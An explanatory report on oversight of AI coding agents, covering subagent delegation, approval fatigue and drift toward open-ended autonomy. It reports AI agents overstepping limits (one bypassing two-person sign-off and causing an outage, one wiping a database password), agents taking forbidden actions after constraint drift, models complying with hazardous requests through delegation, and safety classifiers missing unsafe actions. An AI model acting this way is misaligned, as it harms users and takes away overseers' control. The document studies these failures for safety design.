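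A single agent doing all the work would also need more than 20 approvals, so delegation doesn't explain the whole increase. But that agent would send its approval prompts in order, one job at a time. Prompts from 31 agents arrive mixed together, and most concern jobs the developer never assigned.

Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default and at most 20 running at once. Any more have to wait until a running one finishes. There is no default limit on the total number in a session. Developers can lower both limits and cap spending. One of Anthropic's examples turns off nesting, allows five subagents at a time and stops the work when estimated spending reaches $5.

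Few people could read 620 prompts carefully. Long before the end, the developer would probably start approving them out of fatigue or switch to auto mode. The developer would then depend on the instructions and access each agent received from its parent.

### How a limit gets lost

In the example below, the original instruction is to fix ten old bugs without touching billing. Each agent rewrites the job for the next one, and no rewrite looks unreasonable on its own.

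| Agent | Instruction it receives | Access if parents pass on everything | Access if parents pass on a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | "Fix the ten oldest bugs. Do not touch billing." | Whole repository | Whole repository |
| Subagent | "Fix the wrong dates customers see. Be careful around billing." | Whole repository | Customer pages |
| Subagent's subagent | "Correct the date format wherever it appears." | Whole repository | The profile page |

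The last agent finds the old date format in the billing code. If it has access to the whole repository, it changes the code and truthfully reports that it has corrected the dates. It can't make the change if it has access only to the profile page, even though its instructions no longer include the warning.

Passing on full access widens scope by letting more agents take the same actions. In the tree of 31, it gives that access to 30 more agents, which may not have seen the developer's words. If each parent passes on only part of its access, access shrinks at each level. This protection is incomplete because an edit to code that several parts of the program share could alter invoices without touching the billing folder.

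Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the loss of limits "constraint drift". In one of their examples, a ban on deleting files outside the login folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files". They propose keeping limits as signed records, which software checks before every critical action regardless of what the agent has read. An agent assigned to repair the login code could then write only to the login folder, and the software would block an attempt to delete a test outside it. This works only if every critical action goes through the check and its effects are predicted correctly, which is difficult when an agent can run arbitrary commands.

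*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to such limits at a hand-over. In each of 1,296 trials, a model reviewed an invented office request and correctly identified something that blocked it, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a hand-over note. Finally, a model in a separate call, which could read the note but not the full policy, chose an action.

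When the note passed the block on directly, the final model never took a forbidden action. When the note left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the block lost its force in 76.7% of trials, and the final model took a forbidden action in 60.8%. A chain of summaries weakened the block in 97.2% of trials and led to a forbidden action in 31.9%. Often the subject was still mentioned but the prohibition was gone. One note described the missing approval as a formality, and the final model acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

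The design probably made forbidden actions more likely, because the final model's policy treated the note as authoritative and did not count a caveat alone as a reason to stop. One model also wrote every stage of the chain of summaries in a single response, so the chain was not a real relay. The percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often deployed agents lose limits, but they do show that correct detection at the top of the chain offers little protection further down.

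In one set of tests, adding an explicit stop label to damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73.4%. So "stop: do not edit billing" should survive a hand-over better than an explanation of why billing is sensitive. In another set, telling the final model to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the notes stayed damaged, so another agent that read them without the same instruction would not be protected.

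### What happens when agents instruct each other

Delegation can also change which requests a model complies with. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 hazardous requests that a safe model should refuse. Each model first worked alone. Then one copy received the request and could delegate it to a second copy, which saw only the first copy's instruction. The table gives the share of requests that ended in full compliance or full execution.

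| Model | Alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |

Ying and colleagues attribute the increases to two causes. The first copy refuses less often when it can hand the job to another agent, and the second copy obeys an agent more readily than it would obey a user. Neither explanation fits Claude, for which delegation worked as an extra filter because the first copy refused 71% of the requests outright.

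The increases are hard to interpret for two reasons. The first copy was under pressure, such as a deadline, that the lone model didn't face. The delegation score also counts any case where the second copy fully carried out whatever instruction it received. GPT-5 passed on harmful intent in only 2% of cases, so some of its 37% may have been harmless rewrites. Ying and colleagues instead conclude that the rewriting often failed to remove the harm.

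Making agents accountable had mixed effects. A measure that traced responsibility cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65% to 6%, but raised full execution by GPT-5 from 37% to 53%. A reminder about accountability may therefore not work on every model.

Groups of agents also fail at ordinary work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents deliberated together. The groups failed less because of a first mistake than because they didn't repair it, verify the answer or reach agreement. In 42.9% of these runs, there was a problem with the moderator or the hierarchy. Because all the runs failed, the figures don't measure how often groups succeed.

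Better models may not remove the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a dataset by Cemri and others that covers more than 1,600 runs across seven multi-agent frameworks and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure. Cemri and others argue that capable members can still fail "catastrophically" in a badly designed organisation. Their research dates from 2025, however, and today's models may recover from some of these mistakes.

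Work can deteriorate as it passes through a chain, just as instructions can. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested relays of 20 edits to a document, each with complete instructions, and reported that longer relays and longer documents made the damage worse. The developer may not notice, because faulty multi-agent runs often finish without any error signal (*MAESTRO*, 2026).

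### Credentials for delegated authority

A bug tracker that receives a request from the coding agent may see only the developer's account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a credential that would let the tracker verify that the request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for this developer, and that the developer has permitted the action. The credential would work much like the permission that lets a calendar app read someone's calendar. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes this design as an extension of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards for logins and permissions.

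Adoption is most visible in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction, Visa has a protocol that identifies agents to merchants, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a standard for agents at checkout. This matches the record of agent products, in which limits on spending were the firmest. Shops and banks have reason to demand proof of authority before money moves, whereas a bad edit to a repository usually harms only its owner.

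Proof that a person authorised one agent doesn't control what access the next agent receives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens to which each agent can add restrictions. A token might allow an agent to read one project folder in Google Drive, and the next agent could narrow that access to a single file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may still choose the initial scope. Cryptography stops later agents from widening that scope, but if the orchestrator wrongly decides that fixing a date bug requires access to billing, the token will grant it.

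A tree of agents can also break a limit that each agent respects on its own. Suppose five subagents all see that $100 remains in a shared budget, and each spends $80. *Provable Authority* would prevent this by reserving each amount against the total before any agent receives a credential to spend it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps a session history to block harmful combinations of actions, such as reading customer records and then posting to a public page.

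Revoking authority is harder when agents share helpers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation to it remains valid. This avoids interrupting other people's work, but a developer who cancels one branch of a delegation tree can't assume that every agent on it has lost access.

### Narrow subagents or one broad agent?

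Defenders of delegation can reply that dividing a job makes it safer. A subagent that can only read the login code can't delete a database, and a reviewer can check its short report more easily than the transcript of a twelve-hour run. Claude Code's built-in search agent, for example, has no tools for writing or editing files. Li and colleagues likewise give the agents in their example separate permissions to repair code, run tests and remove temporary files.

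Safin and Balta partly support this, since they accept read-only agents with little supervision. But they say that delegation itself increases autonomy, because a subagent takes over a step that a person would have handled. Claude's results in the delegation test also support the reply, since a second agent gave the system another chance to refuse.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents can fail in ways that its individual members don't, partly because each agent has only part of the information. A narrow assignment limits the damage a subagent can do, but it also limits what the subagent can notice. Tomašev and colleagues add that someone could split a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless. On reliability, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a study of five frameworks and 150 tasks in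 which groups of agents continued to perform worse than single agents, though the models used are now old.

These experiments mostly measured whether groups fail or comply, not how hard their work is for a person to check. On present evidence, the reply is convincing for subagents that have few tools, receive their limits word for word and return something a person or a test can verify. It is much weaker for subagents that inherit everything.

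A subagent with a narrow task may still broaden the work if it can delegate. In Claude Code, a developer can list the types of subagent that the main agent may start, but the software ignores such a list when it appears in a subagent's definition. For a reviewer subagent that should stay read-only, Anthropic recommends removing the tool that starts other agents.

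## Approval: how users hand over decisions

When an agent needs permission to act, most products ask a person. This protects users only if they read the permission prompt and would refuse a bad request. Several studies from 2026 examined whether users do both. Most of the studies concern programmers, and the largest come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied.

### From approving to interrupting

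Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before most actions unless the user told it not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026 to compare users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

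The longest turns also grew. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". For comparison, it cites METR, a group that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

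The comparison is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's figure is the time a person would need, whereas a fast model might do five hours of human work in a 40-minute turn. The smooth rise is better evidence, though the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

The figures on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was a very keen user, averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before that, which would make auto-approval seem to rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic adds that some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to switch it on. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more interruptions anyway.

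Why people interrupted Claude matters more than how often they did. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users' higher interruption rate suggests that they were paying attention, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a dangerous command.

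Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for the lower human involvement on complex tasks by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions don't help during the nightly bug fix, when nobody is there to answer them.

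### Habitual approval

By August, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The 97% alone proves little, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic concludes from the two figures that people think about plans but approve prompts with little thought. That is probably right, although users may also reject a safe plan because another approach would be quicker.

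Many users had stopped answering prompts one by one. Suppose the developer with the failing test sees a prompt every time the agent runs something in Python, gets tired of this, and adds an allow-rule for every command that begins with "python". The agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, including deleting files, so the rule permits almost anything. The rule stays in place after the test passes.

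In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

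The number of requests explains some of this. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week and estimates that permission prompts require dozens to hundreds of security decisions a day. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that an agent hardly saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in the same researchers' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

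Even so, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people do focus their attention sensibly to some extent. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. This is a particular problem for agents with memory, which may record that a developer always approves edits to the settings file when the developer has stopped reading the requests.

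Some prompts don't tell even a careful reader enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

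Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps developers assume they will catch any problem when they read the code, but a command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

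Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear about more incidents and to approve more. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the agents' requests. The participants were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the percentages may not hold for developers generally. Still, the results give reason to doubt that careful people will compensate for weak prompts.

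### One dangerous command

Anthropic directly tested whether users pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode's classifier would have blocked the same commands.

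Of the 1,053 commands, the testers stopped 143 and auto mode stopped 937. Auto mode alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped the same 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
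| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but it may not account for all of it, because people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The developer with 31 agents and 620 prompts would pass the fiftieth prompt before a tenth of the work was done.

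A real developer would probably do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid to get through a session. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 1,053 people did not necessarily see 1,053 different commands, so the sample is better evidence about people than about the classifier.

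Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The next day, Willison agreed that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, and participants saw at most 18 of them and had no other work to do.

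Users still approved two in five of the actions that went too far. They might welcome some of these, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for review, including all seven that went too far, and approved those seven 46% of the time. An automated check can flag every problem and still protect users poorly if they then approve the actions it flags.

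### What is left for the person to do

Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. It advises policymakers against requiring approval of each one, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. On this view, an experienced user who auto-approves actions and interrupts the agent is still overseeing it, perhaps better than a beginner does.

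Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when they have to take over from a failing machine.

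Mitchell and colleagues begin with the load on an agent's user, who has to pursue a goal, approve requests, check results and foresee side effects while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People tend to accept what a system proposes, especially when they are overloaded. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and newcomers may never acquire it.

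They also describe a possible feedback loop that nobody has to intend. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking, which makes the next user even less attentive.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act while its plan is already under way. They say better logs and explanations would not solve the problem either, since reading them takes the same attention that users are running out of. They propose changes to both design and working practice, including deliberate friction and enforced breaks.

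The evidence for fatigue is strong, and the August experiment adds to it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other activities. One cited study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different task from supervising a coding agent. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but no one has yet demonstrated it in a deployed agent.

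Neither side thinks that a stream of prompts gives much protection. They disagree about whether a person who has stopped approving actions can still notice trouble in time. The August experiment can't settle this because it tested only responses to prompts. Researchers would need to plant a harmful step in sessions where the agent runs freely, then record whether the user stops it and whether they do so before the damage. If heavy users did better than beginners on jobs of equal difficulty, Anthropic's interpretation would be much stronger.

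Testing for loss of skill would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign some developers to supervise agents for several months and others to keep writing code themselves, then ask both groups to find planted faults after a rest. A drop from 17% to 5% within a session might disappear overnight, so a difference between rested groups after six months would be much closer to what Bainbridge described.

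The evidence so far is only suggestive. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, experienced users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on stepping in when it matters. But people who had already encountered a failure thought it was easier to notice than others did, so experience may help. Both results concern what users believe they would notice, and the testers' results give reason to distrust such beliefs.

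### Handing the decision to a classifier

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check by a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions skip this check. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because developers can undo them through the project's saved history. Most other actions go to the classifier, including commands, web requests and starting subagents.

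The classifier is itself a language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders any action it would block, using more reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, a user had asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control.

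In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had never mentioned. Agents that save notes make a similar mistake when they treat approval of one edit as permission for a whole class of edits.

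The classifier misses more unsafe actions when instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the classifier with deliberately ambiguous requests. It let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because the agent carried out some of them by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. They caution that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from the testing company Apollo Research, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

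Results from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session, and the difference may partly reflect people choosing different modes for different work.

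For a typical user, then, the classifier is very probably the better check on any single action. Auto mode also restores some checks by suspending allow-rules as broad as the Python one. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request properly.

Better checking also encourages people to leave the agent running. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode could attempt almost eight times as many before the same number got through. A team that goes from a few supervised hours a week to several agents working every night could use up a good part of that margin. Each action would be safer, but the total number of harmful actions might not fall much.

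Anthropic's account of oversight relies on users being able to interrupt, and longer runs also undermine this because they can continue while users are asleep. New users now start with very few approval prompts, before they have the experience that was supposed to make up for having fewer.

The classifier screens for dangerous actions, so it doesn't replace most of what users do when they interrupt an agent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. An agent could work overnight on the wrong part of a program, and the classifier may never block it if each change is safe.

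A standing mandate also makes the classifier's job harder. When an action falls into a risky category, the classifier has to determine whether the user consented to it, based on what the user wrote. "Delete the branch I made yesterday" clearly authorizes the deletion. But if an agent told to "keep this codebase healthy" tries to delete thirty old branches because they clutter the project, the classifier has to determine whether that instruction gave permission.

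## Does narrow use lead to open-ended autonomy? The argument and its objections

A developer who switches on auto-approve gives up a little control and saves a little time. Concessions like this might add up, until an agent that once fixed a single failing test has charge of the whole codebase. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Each small widening of an agent's scope saves its user time or attention.
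2. People judge each widening alone, so nobody judges the sum.
3. People seldom reverse a widening.
4. So agents come to hold mandates that nobody granted as a whole.

Suppose a developer sets up the nightly bug fix in March. In April, she connects the live error reports because pasting them in by hand is tedious. In June, she adds an allow-rule for every command that begins with "python", and in August she adds "and fix anything else you notice" to the prompt. Each change takes a minute or less. By September, the agent is working under something close to the instruction "Keep this codebase healthy", which the team might have argued about for a week if someone had proposed it all at once.

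The argument that narrow use leads to open-ended autonomy is a slippery slope argument. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on such arguments, explains that one justified decision can make the next more likely without making it inevitable, or even very likely. The claim is therefore about a tendency across many agents, and one agent that stays narrow for years doesn't refute it.

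### The tool AI debate

People argued about whether AI would stay in a narrow role long before AI agents were on sale. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the passage. In Karnofsky's sense, a tool works out which action would score best on some measure and reports it to a person, while an agent also carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks the routes and leaves the driver to choose. Karnofsky thought programmers could build even a very capable AI without the execution step, and that it would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

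Karnofsky's "agent" is a program that maximises a fixed measure, which doesn't obviously describe today's coding agents. But he relied on the same safeguard that permission prompts were meant to provide, a person between the recommendation and the action. He also said that if a tool needed to collect data, people could loosen this safeguard by letting the tool skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

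A systems administrator who commented on the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described a habit of giving a program the power to act with as little human input as possible once it answers a question reliably. The administrator calls the move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression", and adds that learning to do this without causing damage took long experience and many errors.

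The essayist Gwern turned that observation into a prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's checks take up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A human who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed, however fast the algorithm becomes.

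The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Suppose a coding job takes the agent 20 minutes and the developer's approvals another 20. Removing the approvals cuts the job from 40 minutes to 20. If a new model does the agent's part in 2 minutes, the job takes 22 minutes with approvals and 2 without, so removing them makes it 11 times faster. The developer works at the same speed as before, but the better model has raised the approvals' share of the total time from half to about 91%.

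Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what data to look at and how long to think. An agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting its answer, so with enough experience it should do at least as well. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

Product history supports the economic argument better than the argument about intelligence. OpenAI merged its research and browsing agents partly because users wanted an agent that could research a trip and then book it. But language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting text, without acting on anything. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after only that kind of training. Training through action came afterwards. Edward Sun of OpenAI told Sequoia Capital in an interview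 that the company trained ChatGPT agent by giving it hard tasks and a set of tools, then rewarding it for completing the tasks correctly and efficiently.

Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could be useful while only giving answers, as ChatGPT mostly did for its first two years. He was also right that programmers could separate calculation from execution. But that separation made execution easy to add later, since much of it sits in the scaffolding rather than the model. Mitchell and colleagues defend a weaker version of his proposal, in which systems are semi-autonomous and people keep some control. This approach works only if people don't keep reducing that control.

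Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected something in between, with advanced AI arriving as a large collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, and agents as one kind of product among many. Competition would lead people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, but would give them little reason to hand over strategy. There is usually time to think about strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

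Some organisations do divide the work this way. One respondent interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described AI models writing code and reviewing each other's code while people kept control of the software's overall structure. Salesforce's fixed topics also resemble Drexler's bounded services.

Consumer products fit Drexler's distinction between speed and strategy less well. Pulse and dots took over choosing what to work on, which is strategy on a small scale, while users still had to approve a dinner purchase. The limits on these products depend more on how serious a mistake would be than on that distinction. But Drexler was writing about senior decision-makers and much higher stakes, so a dinner order is hardly a fair test of his argument.

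### Function creep and the normalisation of deviance

Legal scholars use the term "function creep" for technology that gradually outgrows its purpose. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. For example, police might begin to search for suspects in a database built for issuing licences. According to a summary of the work for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, function creep differs from ordinary innovation in that people fail to acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion.

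That describes the August edit to the nightly agent's prompt rather well. Adding "And fix anything else you notice" lets the agent decide what needs fixing instead of the team, though it looks like one more small addition.

The analogy is weaker for a system that has no proper activity to depart from. The nightly bug fix has one, but a dot, which OpenAI sells as an agent "built to handle everything", does not. In a related criticism of the usual account of function creep, an essay from the AI Now Institute argues that being able to add functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so creep is how they normally work. The database example also differs because the licence-holders had no say in the change, whereas a developer who widens an agent's scope chooses to and benefits from it.

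The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a process in which a practice that violates safety norms comes to seem normal because it is repeated without causing a disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until those who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

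Users of agents can make the same mistake. Suppose a nightly agent has a 1% chance of doing serious damage on each run. The chance that it gets through 50 nights without doing any is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A developer who widens its access after 50 clean nights has learned very little about a risk of that size, and nothing about the risk with the wider access. Willison (2025) had a similar worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Discussing an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm.

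Vaughan's account, however, requires a norm that people violate. A user who accepts auto mode follows the manufacturer's default and breaks no rule. Barkett and colleagues note that industry practice becomes the baseline when a technology is too new to have mature standards, so people may never see a gradual change as deviance. They also focus mainly on the companies that build AI, and they chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can explain how drift leads to disaster but not how often it does.

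Boeing's MCAS, one of those cases, is closer to a coding agent than *Challenger* is. Boeing designed this flight-control software for the 737 MAX to act only in rare situations when the plane's nose pitched steeply upwards. During development, Boeing expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable, but together the changes made the system dangerous. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data led the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

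### Does each widening save attention?

Permission prompts require users' attention, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives this as the reason users resort to automatic approval. Other users give an agent more access to get more work out of it. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who enjoyed giving coding agents "more and more permissions and freedom" to see how productive they could become. One agent with access to Yegge's live cloud systems promptly wiped a database password and locked the network.

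Only the longest Claude Code turns grew much, however. Anthropic found that turn length stayed fairly stable at almost every percentile below the 99th, and attributes this to a rapid influx of new users, who give the agent less freedom. If so, each user could have gradually given the agent more freedom without changing the overall figures. Detecting this would require data that followed the same people over time.

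An agent with more authority can also take up more of its owner's attention. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents had timers and scheduled jobs that would have let them pursue goals on their own, but they rarely used them and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions. One agent, Ash, did so even after being told to act autonomously. This may be partly because the timers often failed to fire, and newer models are reportedly better at judging when to check in. But an owner who has to keep answering an always-on agent's questions has little incentive to widen its scope further.

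The argument doesn't depend on every widening of a task saving effort. A few that do are enough, because people will tend to keep those and abandon the rest. But that means people do sometimes reverse a widening, at least when it annoys them.

### Does nobody judge the sum?

"Drift" is a poor word for the move toward open-ended autonomy, because AI companies chose the general direction openly. In the Sequoia interview, Isa Fulford said OpenAI had "intentionally kept it quite open-ended" when designing ChatGPT agent, partly to see what people would do with it. Anthropic published its guide to always-on agents after customers asked how to build them, including companies that wanted to make their existing agents more proactive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise describes AI companies as trying to make their systems agentic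 because users want it and it makes business sense.

A company can decide to offer standing agents without judging any particular one. It doesn't know that a developer has connected an email account, allowed every Python command and told the agent to fix whatever it notices. The developer made each of those choices but may never have considered them together, so no one may have judged the combination.

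In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems. It took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the incident in a collection of 695 documented failures. The assignment was narrow, and probably nobody had decided that a bug fix should come with that much access. The agent got it from an engineer who needed it for other work.

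Some organisations do assess an AI system's overall autonomy and limit it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports that several safety-critical organisations deliberately restrict AI to completing code inside components that people have defined. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations set an allowed level of autonomy for each application. At the lowest of its five levels, agents perform bounded tasks only when a person calls on them, and at the highest, the organisation delegates operational authority to them. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay within the lowest three levels. Even if that forecast is wrong, an organisation that has to write down a level must at least consider the agent as a whole.

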